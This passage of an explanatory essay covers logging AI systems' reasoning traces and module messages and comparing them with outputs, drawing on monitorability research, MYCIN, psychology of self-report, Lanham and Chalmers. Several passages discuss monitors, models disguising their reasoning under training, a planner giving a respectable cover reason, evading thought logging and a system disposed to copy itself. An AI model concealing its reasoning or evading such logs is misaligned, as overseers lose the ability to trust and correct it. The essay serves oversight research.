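# Logging an AI system's intermediate thoughts and comparing them with its outputs

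## What is being logged, and what is it compared with?

Logging an AI system's intermediate thoughts means keeping a time-ordered record, in ordinary language, of what the system or its parts produce before the final answer. A "thought" can be a working note, a plan that one program sends to another, or a sentence that a researcher's tool generates about the state of a network. The output is the answer or action that leaves the system and affects a user or the world. Comparing the log with the output can show where the output omits something in the log or adds something that the log lacks.

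That someone may be a person or another AI model, and researchers call either one a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor is now commonly a language model, which reviews a system's actions, its written reasoning or both. If the monitor flags a response, the operators can block it, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

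### How a language model produces text

Most of these systems are built around a language model, which is a type of neural network. A neural network is a program made of layers of connected units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Each layer turns the data it receives into a more abstract representation (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

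The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Portugal is", it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. In a transformer, the design behind most leading models, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each token draw on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "Lisbon" should get a high one. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. The calculation repeats with each new token included until the text is complete, so a three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred passes through the model.

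Activations are the numbers the network computes between the words that go in and the words that come out. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes them as "long lists of numbers." Unlike the weights, which are the same for every request, activations are new each time and carry whatever the network has computed about that particular input. Nobody can simply read them, which is much of the reason for wanting a log in words.

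Most frontier models still write one token after another, but a few generate text differently. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. A later word can influence an earlier one, so the order of the words on the page doesn't show the order in which the model settled on them.

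### The reasoning trace

Many current models write a long text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once proposes a sugar cube and then defends it line by line. A model that reasons before answering goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean.

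The trace helps because a transformer can bring a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token and reading it in again. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Passes for later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones, but only in the same direction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point. It describes the text as a form of working memory, much like the paper a person uses to multiply two four-digit numbers.

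This gives a reader of the trace access to some, but not all, of the real computation. Korbak and colleagues stress that other relevant reasoning may never be written down. On easier tasks, a model may also write out steps it did not need, simply because it tends to. A complete trace is not available in any case. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a text listing every influence on an answer would amount to a transcript of the network's entire internal calculation. They ask only that a trace mention the key factors.

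It also matters which text a log contains. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation shown to the user. A summary can omit hesitation and changes of course, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Someone who compares an output with a summary may therefore miss a doubt that was plain in the raw trace.

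### Systems with several modules

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to book a flight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An agent is a system that pursues a goal with limited supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to its tools.

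A module is a part of a system that has its own job and produces a result other parts use. One module might plan, another might describe a camera image, and another might check a draft for errors. Some modules are language models, and two modules may be the same model with different instructions. Others are ordinary code, such as a program that queries an airline's database.

Dividing a system up like this makes it convenient to record what passes between its parts. For example, the scaffolding can save a timestamped copy of whatever the planner sends to the search program. That copy does not show the work inside the planner. To record some of that work, the designers would also have to save the planner's reasoning trace.

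### Three kinds of log

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, including prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls and their results, timestamps and error codes. Comparing thoughts with outputs requires a narrower set of records, the entries written in words before the final output. These entries differ greatly in what wrote them and in whether the system later used them.

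Some of the logged text is working material, mainly the reasoning trace. The model writes the trace and then takes it as input while producing the answer, so the trace could affect what the model writes next.

Other entries are messages between modules. A message passes one module's result to another, often with little information about how the sending module reached it. How much the message affects the receiving module's output depends on what else that module can see. If it also has the user's original request, an image, or its own database connection, it may produce much the same result whatever the message contains.

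A separate tool, such as Anthropic's, generates a sentence describing a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The model under study does not use this description to produce its answer. The description may capture something the model never wrote down, but it may also be wrong, since the tool sometimes invents details.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a related term, "thought logging", in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for recording an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar states over time. The term specifies what the record should contain, but not whether the contents come from written reasoning, activations or some other source.

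### An invented log

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a return flight from Manchester to Lisbon, leaving on Friday and coming back on Monday, for under £250 and without an early start. The assistant has two language models, a planner and a writer, as well as a flight-search program and a fare checker. Its log might look like this.

| Time | Module | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Planner | Return trip, Manchester to Lisbon, Friday to Monday. Budget £250. Look for direct flights. |
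| 09:14:06 | Flight search | Three direct return fares: £188 (leaves 06:10), £214 (leaves 11:40), £239 (leaves 17:25). |
| 09:14:09 | Planner | User wants no early start, so drop the 06:10. The 11:40 is cheaper than the 17:25. Choose the 11:40. |
| 09:14:12 | Fare checker | The £214 fare is non-refundable. |
| 09:14:15 | Planner | Offer the 11:40 flight. Ask the user to confirm before any payment. |

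The writer then produces the final message:

> I found a direct return flight from Manchester to Lisbon for £214, leaving at 11:40 on Friday and coming back on Monday. It is the cheapest direct flight without an early start, and the airline is rarely late on this route. Shall I book it?

Most of this message agrees with the log. The price and departure time match the search results, and the point about the early start matches the planner's entry at 09:14:09. But the message omits that the ticket is non-refundable, which the fare checker logged, and no entry supports the claim that the airline is rarely late.

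A monitor would still have to judge how much these discrepancies matter. Any short message leaves things out, and this user probably wouldn't mind the omission of the 06:10 flight. Omitting the refund terms is more serious for someone who is about to pay. The punctuality claim may be true, but the log doesn't show whether the writer reproduced a fact from its training text or generated a phrase that is common in flight recommendations. If the user accepted the offer, the payment would also be an output, and the monitor could check that the amount charged was £214.

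All five entries are messages between modules. The planner may have written a page of reasoning trace before sending its 09:14:09 message, computing a new set of activations for each token. A fuller log would include the trace, and perhaps descriptions of the activations, which might not agree with the message.

### Order, cause and description

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls agreement between a reasoning trace and the final output "thought-response consistency", and treats it as separate from whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. The travel assistant shows why this distinction is needed.

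Even if the assistant's log and message agreed on every point, the log might not show why the assistant recommended the 11:40 flight. An entry can come before an output without causing it. The writer might always recommend the flight that an airline has paid to promote, and would then have produced the same message if the planner had chosen the 17:25. Even if changing the entry would have changed the message, the entry might not describe how the system reached its choice. The writer might follow the planner, but the planner might have chosen the flight because of the promotion and added the sentence about early starts as a respectable reason. The log would look the same in both cases.

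Bürger and colleagues give a less sinister example from medicine. A model may be unable to diagnose a patient without first converting laboratory values into familiar units in its reasoning trace. Once the conversion is written, the patient's age can affect the answer within a single pass through the network, even if the trace never mentions age. Every line of the trace could be true, and the diagnosis would depend on it, yet a doctor reading it would not learn that age had played a part.

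Researchers therefore assess a log's faithfulness and its monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately the log describes the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the available log and output. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one does not establish the other. For example, a monitor could detect the missing refund terms without information about why the planner chose that flight. A perfectly accurate log of the choice could also be too long or too technical for the monitor to find the fault.

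## Who proposed logging machine thoughts, and what should a log contain?

Researchers compared records of thought with behaviour long before there were language models. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, developed the General Problem Solver with the programmer J. C. Shaw. The program tackled problems such as logic proofs by comparing its current expression with the target, picking out a difference, and looking for a step that would reduce it. As it ran, it printed a trace of its goals and the steps it tried. Newell and Simon also asked students to solve the same problems while talking aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. They took a close match as evidence that the student was solving the problem in much the same way as the program.

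Psychologists use the term "think-aloud protocol" for a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. Waterman and Newell, at Carnegie-Mellon University, tried to automate the analysis of these protocols with a program called PAS-I. From a protocol, PAS-I produced a description of how the person's knowledge changed as they worked. This description was a kind of thought log, although it recorded a human's thoughts and was based only on speech.

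Newell and Simon understood the program's trace because they had designed the program that printed it. They had more reason to doubt that the student's words were an accurate record of the student's thinking. A language model's reasoning trace is more like the student's words, because its developers can't look up the steps the model follows, which nobody wrote down.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

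In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a treatment. It used hundreds of if-then rules supplied by medical experts. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how a doctor could question the program while it worked.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It searched for rules that could meet the goal, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. It prompted the doctor for facts as it needed them. As it ran, it built a record called the history tree. Each entry held a goal and the step MYCIN had taken towards it, either prompting for a fact or trying a rule. If a rule had failed, the entry also gave the reason.

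In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program responded that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already held, because the organism was gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next goal in the chain, identifying the organism itself. The doctor could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established a condition. For the oxygen finding, the program named the rule it had used, and for the stain, it printed "You said so"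 and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations were in English because MYCIN's designers had built every rule from about sixty standard parts, each with its own phrase template. The explanation program looked up the rules MYCIN had used and translated them. The record was of the computation itself, so the program did not have to guess what MYCIN had done. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could trace it back, rule by rule, to the facts entered at the keyboard.

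The record still left out a good deal. Clancey discovered this when he reused MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule stopped MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children younger than eight. MYCIN could show a student that it had applied the rule, but it had no information about the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

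MYCIN also couldn't explain why it considered things in a particular order. It established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had listed the conditions in that order. When several rules bore on the same goal, it tried them in numerical order, which reflected only when people had typed them in. A student who asked why one question came before another could get an accurate answer without learning anything about how a good doctor decides what to check first.

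Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. When they did justify a rule, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not describing steps they had consciously taken.

### Can people report their own reasoning?

Psychologists were debating the same difficulty. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

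Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than looking inward and finding the reasons there. Better fabric is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings, unlike a place at the end of the row. Such an answer can still be right if the real cause happens to be plausible. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They do not claim that people could never report accurately, for example if someone trained them to pay attention to a decision and then interrupted them in the middle of it.

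Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had earlier compared students with the General Problem Solver, replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of verbal reports depends largely on what people report and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. People who talk while working mostly voice those contents, while people who answer questions later have to retrieve them and may fill any gaps by inference. On this account, a shopper who never attended to the position of the stockings has no memory of its influence to report. They add that some of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could not have been answered from memory. For instance, people asked why they accepted more electric shock than average had never compared themselves with the other participants.

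In support, they cite Dulany and O'Connell's repeat of a card-sorting experiment. The original study had appeared to show that people's stated rules did not control what they did. When the experimenters rewarded people for stating the right rule, participants stated it, or one that gave similar results, on 92.8% of trials but put the card in the right pile on only 76.8%. Dulany and O'Connell found that the rules were ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards. New participants who knew the rules from the start misplaced the same proportion of cards. Dulany and O'Connell then compared each placement with what the participant had just said, and found a mismatch on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

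That agreement is impressive, but it comes from a task in which people hold a single explicit rule in mind and apply it at once. It is weak evidence about preferences that form without anyone noticing how. The words could also have matched the actions without describing everything that led to them.

Both papers discuss an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people who had first seen a useless hint credited that one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one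 step did report the real hint. The answer had seemed to come all at once to those who didn't report it.

Ericsson and Simon base their argument on a theory of human memory, so it doesn't establish that a language model's text is reliable. Their practical advice is easier to apply to models. A record made during the work is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, and specific entries are better than general ones. Someone who says only that they used subgoals could be guessing. If they immediately name particular subgoals that fit the problem and the rest of the evidence, the report is much harder to explain unless they really used them. Ericsson and Simon also warn against inferring much from silence, because people leave out steps that practice has made automatic and tend to stop talking when a task gets hard.

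### Lanham's proposal for overseeing language models

By 2022 researchers had found that language models did better on logic and mathematics problems when prompted to work step by step. Tamera Lanham, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed using the resulting text for oversight. The model would have to write out its reasoning, and people or automated tools would read it before the answer took effect. They might find a plan to deceive the user or gain power even when the answer looked harmless.

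Lanham called reasoning "authentic" if overseers could trust that they hadn't missed any objectionable reasoning. Researchers would first need tests for this, and then models that passed them. They could then block any output that came from unacceptable reasoning, or train the model to reason acceptably, though Lanham warned that such training might lead it to disguise its reasoning instead. Written reasoning has a great advantage over human thought for researchers, who can change the text as well as read it and see how the answer changes. Lanham still described the first set of tests as far from foolproof.

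In the discussion that followed, a researcher from the organisation Ought defined authentic reasoning more exactly, as reasoning that is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. In the travel assistant example described earlier, if the planner's notes were clear and the writer followed them, but they left out the airline's paid promotion, they would be legible and causally responsible but incomplete. If the notes mentioned the promotion but the writer chose a flight without using them, they would not be causally responsible for the choice. The researcher also wanted systems that reasoned this way to perform as well as systems trained only on their results, since developers would otherwise have little reason to use them.

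Another participant objected that an AI system could do enormous damage without having any objectionable thoughts. They argued that most of the extinctions humans have caused came from changing species' environments for other purposes, and that an AI system pursuing a vast engineering project might harm people in the same way. The log could be legible and complete, and the reasoning in it could have produced the system's actions, without any mention of people. To raise the alarm, the monitor would have to work out the consequences of a complicated plan itself. Lanham accepted that the proposal did not cover this danger and was meant only for reasoning that overseers would reject if they saw it.

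Participants also worried that a system that had to explain every step in writing might perform worse than one that did not, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. Reasoning in writing has since become common, so any loss in performance seems acceptable for many tasks, but models may leave out the considerations that are hardest to put into words.

Another doubt was that researchers might need to understand the network's internal workings before they could test whether a model's text reflects all of its thinking. The proposal would then have replaced one hard problem with another just as hard.

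### Chalmers's thought logging

Chalmers's thought logger is a separate program that takes in facts about an AI system's computation, perhaps along with facts about its surroundings, and produces a running list of the system's "propositional attitudes". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition. Someone might believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or give rain a probability of one in four, which philosophers call a credence. They might also suppose that it will rain in order to work out whether a match would go ahead.

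Chalmers argues that a list of concepts would not be enough. If a tool for reading networks showed that the concepts "kill" and "humans" were both active, the list would be the same whether the system was representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

Adding propositions removes that ambiguity, but the log still doesn't show whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. If a system represents that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, a bank would want to know which it is. Similarly, a system for forecasting conflicts ought to believe that a war has begun when one has, and its operators should worry only if war is one of its goals.

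Chalmers illustrates the idea with a very simple log for a chess program, which comes to this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Queen to f8 |

A list of active concepts such as "queen", "f8" and "winning" could describe a program that expects to win by moving its queen to f8, or one that is worried about its opponent's queen. Recording the program's attitudes also helps to diagnose mistakes. If it moves its queen to f8 and loses, the log shows that it was trying to win but misjudged the position.

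For a fuller entry, Chalmers turns to the philosopher David Lewis. In a 1974 paper, Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about his mind, and asked how one could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis's format for the answer has a place for the person, the attitude (belief or desire), its degree and its time. The proposition then appears as a sentence, together with the context and the language in which to read it. An entry for the travel assistant's planner might be filled in like this, with an invented degree:

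| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The planner |
| Attitude and degree | Believes, 0.95 |
| Time | 09:14:09 |
| Sentence | "The user does not want to leave early." |
| Context | This request for a flight from Manchester to Lisbon |
| Language | English |

The context is needed because "the user" refers to a different person in every conversation. The degree adds information missing from the planner's original note, which didn't show whether the planner was nearly certain of the user's wishes or was guessing from a vague remark.

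Lewis hoped that philosophers could analyse every other attitude in terms of belief and desire. Chalmers would let the log include other attitudes if they turn out to be needed, and would allow new notation for thoughts that neither our language nor the system's own can express. Such notation may be unavoidable for systems that use categories people have no words for, but most people could not read a log that relied heavily on it.

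### How much to record

Even a modest system may have infinitely many beliefs, in which case a complete log of them would never end. For example, anyone who believes that Lisbon is in Portugal is arguably also disposed to believe that Lisbon is in Portugal or Madrid is in France, and any other claim could replace the one about Madrid.

Chalmers suggests limiting the log to "occurrent" attitudes, the ones active at the time. In a neural network these would be in the activations, whereas dormant ("dispositional") attitudes would be in the weights. He also considers recording only the most significant attitudes, or searching for all those that meet a given criterion.

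Each of these makes the log finite by leaving out something that could matter. A system might be disposed to copy itself to another computer if it got the chance, but a log of active attitudes would not show this until the chance came, which might be too late. To rank attitudes by significance, someone has to decide in advance what is significant, and a search finds only what someone thought to look for. For a monitor, the best compromise may be to log active judgements continuously and search separately for a few dangerous goals, while accepting that the list of goals will be incomplete.

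Chalmers would also like the log to show how its entries are connected. "Reason logging" links an earlier attitude to a later one if the first played a substantial role in forming the second. In the chess log, a link would join the judgement about f8 to the goal of moving the queen there. MYCIN's history tree similarly linked each new goal to the rule that had raised it. For the travel assistant, reason logging would show whether the planner chose the 11:40 flight because of the user's wishes or because of a promotion. Reason logging is harder than listing attitudes because every link is a claim about causes.

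"Mechanism logging" would also record the internal machinery responsible for each attitude, such as a particular group of units in the network. Chalmers expects links between reasons to help ordinary readers and mechanistic details to help scientists. Neither kind of log would have given Clancey's students the medical case against tetracycline, because MYCIN contained no representation of it for a logger to find. Chalmers also raises the possibility of "consciousness logging", a record of a system's conscious states, but that would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to experience.

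### What makes an internal state mean something?

A thought logger has to turn numbers into sentences, so it needs a principle for deciding what the numbers represent. Lewis's paper was a reply to Donald Davidson, who had set a similar puzzle but let the interpreter use only behaviour. Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Chalmers's version allows all the computational facts, including a network's structure, weights and activations. Engineers can obtain nearly all of these, and can run the system again under different conditions, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they don't have a complete theory of how to get from those facts to beliefs and goals. Chalmers calls the study of this question "psychosemantics", a term he takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

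Most theories in the field rely on one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about. If a unit in a network is active when there is a cat in the picture and inactive otherwise, that suggests it represents cats. The match has to hold under the relevant conditions, which for a network might be its training conditions. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what the system does with it. If researchers increase the unit's activity and the system starts to talk about cats or look for them, that is a different kind of evidence that the unit represents cats.

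A thermostat shows why a logger would need to know both what a state varies with and how the system uses it. The thermostat's sensor reading rises and falls with the room's temperature, so by the information principle a reading of 60 represents that the room is at 60 degrees. Its setting of 70 doesn't vary with the room's temperature. We call the setting a goal because the thermostat runs the heating until the reading matches it.

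Use alone often doesn't settle what a system believes or desires. Chalmers cites the rule of thumb that a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring it about, provided its beliefs are true. When the chess program moves its queen to f8, it may want to win and believe the move is strong, or want to lose and believe the move is a blunder. To tell which, a logger would need evidence about the belief that did not come from the move, such as an internal state that was regularly active in winning positions during training. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which do not appear in front of a sensor.

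So a logger should have evidence of both kinds before it records a belief or goal. Chalmers judges that no existing technique does this broadly and reliably, and he expects the work to take decades. He also notes that, in principle, a logger could not always identify an attitude that depended on whether a program eventually stops, because no procedure can determine this for every possible program. In practice, the lack of a theory is a far bigger obstacle.

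### Objections to thought logging

Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs. If belief requires consciousness, understanding or a mind that these systems lack, then a log of their beliefs describes something that does not exist. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Whether a system also has real beliefs is a separate question, which he thinks better tools for reading networks might help to answer.

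This is enough for much of what a monitor needs. Someone who reads that the chess program has the goal of moving its queen to f8 can expect the move, whether or not machines have minds. But readers will take "believes" in its ordinary sense. They may assume, for instance, that a system with a belief will give the same answer tomorrow, when a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Chalmers replies that in such cases the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. If he is right, the log should present each one as a judgement made at a particular moment.

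MYCIN's history shows how labels can mislead. Clancey once wrote "What Mycin Knows" on a printout of its rules. More than a decade later, he concluded that a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." MYCIN acted on those rules, so they could count as its own in Chalmers's thin sense, but the understanding behind them belonged to the doctors.

Another objection is that AI systems do have internal representations, but belief and desire are the wrong categories for them. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that these are crude terms from everyday psychology. They might suit a neural network even less than a brain. Chalmers agrees that researchers may have to replace them with more precise terms. But he thinks that something close to a goal and something close to a model of the world will remain, because without them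 it is hard to explain what either people or AI systems do. He concedes that a purely algorithmic account may predict a system's behaviour better. But people could hardly follow such an account, and it would not give them the system's reasons or show what it had in common with other systems.

Chalmers makes a good case that goals are worth talking about, but it is less clear that a logger can write them down one per line. A mouse's brain contains something like a map of its surroundings, and a list of sentences is an awkward way to describe a map. Similarly, a network might have many weak tendencies that no single sentence captures. Chalmers allows for contents that do not have the form of sentences, and he points out that beliefs and desires can explain what a system does even if the system is not built out of them. In that case the log entries are approximations, and researchers can test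 whether they are roughly right by using them to predict what the system does in situations they have not yet tried. If the predictions keep failing, the categories need to change.

The last main objection is that a thought's content depends partly on the thinker's environment. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When a person there thinks about "water", they are thinking about that other liquid, even if everything in their head matches what is in the head of someone on Earth. By the same reasoning, two AI systems with identical activations could have different beliefs, and a logger that examined only the network would not detect the difference.

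Chalmers suggests giving the logger information about the environment. Alternatively, the logger could record just "narrow content", the part of a thought's meaning that depends only on the system's internal state. It could also combine the two approaches, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" when the facts about the environment are unknown.

Such a substitution could leave out information a monitor needs. Suppose the travel assistant's developers sometimes connect it to a test copy of the airline's database. The planner's activations might be the same in a test as in real use. A narrow entry such as "the flight listed at 11:40 costs £214" would be accurate in both cases and would explain the planner's choice equally well, but a monitor couldn't tell from it whether a real customer was about to pay. The developers know which database they have connected, so they can easily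 add that fact to the log. It would be harder to work out what a state came to refer to during training on billions of pages of text, and Chalmers accepts that some of the relevant facts may be unknown. The objection therefore means that developers can't read every belief from the network alone, but they could still keep a useful log.

Chalmers writes that a sophisticated AI system could find many ways to evade thought logging, and he does not claim that logging would make AI safe. He also raises a question of privacy, because a log of an assistant's thoughts may reveal a great deal about the user, much as a diary or a recorded conversation would. If some future AI systems are conscious and can reflect on their own lives, logging their thoughts might violate their privacy too, and people would have to weigh that against the harm a log could prevent.

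## How does a system of modules produce a log in words?

Chalmers's thought logger would have to work out a system's beliefs and goals from the numbers inside it. A log is much easier to get if the system's modules already communicate in sentences, because the scaffolding can save each sentence they send. Researchers have built robots and software agents that work this way, often for reasons that had little to do with transparency.

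### Inner speech as a channel between modules

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a language model is poorly suited to be a complete mind but could serve well as part of one. On its own, the model has no memory that carries over between conversations, no lasting goals, and no senses that give it a single view of the world. A chatbot may respond angrily to an insult, but if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. Buckner proposes surrounding the model with modules for perception, memory, imagination and action, and using its text to coordinate them, much as people use the voice in their heads.

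The psychology behind this goes back to a disagreement between Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, two pioneers in the study of child development. Both noticed that young children talk aloud to themselves. Piaget saw this as immature conversation that would disappear as children learned to take account of a listener. Vygotsky thought children were using the words to guide what they did. A child learning to tie a shoe has to remember the steps, watch the laces and keep the goal in mind, and a rhyme about rabbit ears can help with all three. Vygotsky thought this talk later drops to a mutter and then goes silent, but continues to help adults solve problems.

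Some experiments suggest that adults use inner speech to combine information from different sources. Buckner cites Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, who found that repeating unrelated sentences made people worse at finding their bearings when they had to combine the geometry of their surroundings with other cues. But inner speech doesn't seem to be essential. People who report having very little of it do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, yet they seem to switch between tasks about as well as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) notes a recent challenge to Vygotsky's evidence that children's talk turns into inner speech. Engineers can borrow the design without settling how inner speech works in people, provided that the design works in machines.

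The design produces a readable log because a language model writes one token at a time. The other modules may work at the same time on camera images, stored memories and motor commands, but whatever passes through the model comes out as a single sequence. Because the model learned from human writing, it uses the words people use for goals and causes, so a person can read the same text that the modules use. If the modules exchanged lists of numbers instead, someone would have to record the data sent over every connection and find a way to decode it.

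Buckner mainly wants to make AI systems more flexible, so readability is a by-product, and modules can work together without it. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network and a transformer exchange coded pieces of a picture, so a log of that exchange would contain no words. A system could easily connect some modules through text and others through codes like these, and some information would then bypass the text.

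Even when the modules use words, those words may not serve the purpose a reader expects. Buckner discusses an experiment by Pfau and colleagues, who trained models to write a string of dots before answering, so a log of the intermediate work would contain only dots. With the dots, the models solved between 94% and 100% of problems that they could not solve without them, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Buckner also allows that other modules may be unable to interpret the text well enough to use it.

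Philosophers disagree about whether human inner speech expresses thoughts that occurred elsewhere, helps people think, or is itself a kind of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who repeats "six" during mental arithmetic because they will need the number later. That word is part of the calculation, but a remark such as "nearly done" might not be. A machine's log can contain both kinds of entry, and a reader may be unable to tell them apart.

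### A robot that puts blocks in mismatched bowls

Buckner's leading example is the robot in *Inner Monologue* (2022), by Huang, Xia and colleagues at Google. In earlier systems, a language model planned a robot's actions but received no reports back, so it would continue with its plan even if the robot had dropped something. Huang and colleagues added reports from other modules to the model's prompt as the robot worked. They gave the model a few worked examples but did not train it further. The prompt grew into a shared record of the instruction, the robot's actions and the results.

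Three modules write most of this record. The scene describer lists the objects and where they are. The planner, which is the language model, sets goals and chooses the next action. The success detector reports whether that action worked. In some versions, the planner can also write a question about the scene, which a person or an image-reading model answers.

In one simulated task, a person asks the robot to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. The log below follows Buckner's account, with simplified wording.

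| Source | Text added to the shared prompt |
|---|---|
| Person | Move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. |
| Scene describer | The yellow block is in the yellow bowl, the blue block in the blue bowl and the red block in the red bowl. |
| Planner | Goal: yellow block in the blue bowl, red block in the yellow bowl, blue block in the red bowl. |
| Planner | Pick up the yellow block and place it in the blue bowl. |
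| Success detector | The action succeeded. |
| Scene describer | The yellow block is in the blue bowl. |
| Planner | Still to do: red block in the yellow bowl, blue block in the red bowl. |

The loop repeats until every block is in place. If a bowl can hold more than one block, eight arrangements would satisfy the instruction, and the log shows which one the planner chose. A monitor could then notice if the yellow block ended up in the red bowl, which would satisfy the instruction but not match the plan. The log does not show why the planner chose this arrangement over the other seven. It also does not record how the robot moved, because a separate controller turns "pick up the yellow block" into motion.

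The reports helped. The system completed the task in 62% of attempts with only a list of objects, 76% with success reports, and 86% with scene descriptions. In the version with scene descriptions, the planner also wrote down what remained to be done after each step, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement. The percentages also don't show that the planner used any particular entry, and *Inner Monologue* records cases in which it ignored feedback.

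In the simulation, scripts supplied the scene and success reports, so those entries are more dependable than they would be on a real robot. On a real table, where one object can hide another, Huang and colleagues used an object-recognition program. If such a program mistakes one block for another, the mistake goes into the log and the planner acts on it. If the robot then moves the wrong block, a reader can at least see what information the planner had.

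The log can also explain behaviour that would otherwise look odd. In another test, the robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, and it started with a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy to lift. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot finished the task. Someone watching without the log would have seen the robot switch blocks without knowing why. However, the planner did not have to work out why the lift had failed, because the hint gave the reason.

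### A robot that talks to itself while laying a table

In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) of the University of Palermo describe how Pepper, a humanoid robot, talks to itself aloud while laying a table with a human partner. This is closer to the talk that Vygotsky heard from children. Pepper's program uses ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought. The robot produces a sentence, processes it as something it has heard, and retrieves another sentence or an action from memory. The designers wrote the contents of that memory, including the rules of etiquette, and the robot does not learn new ones.

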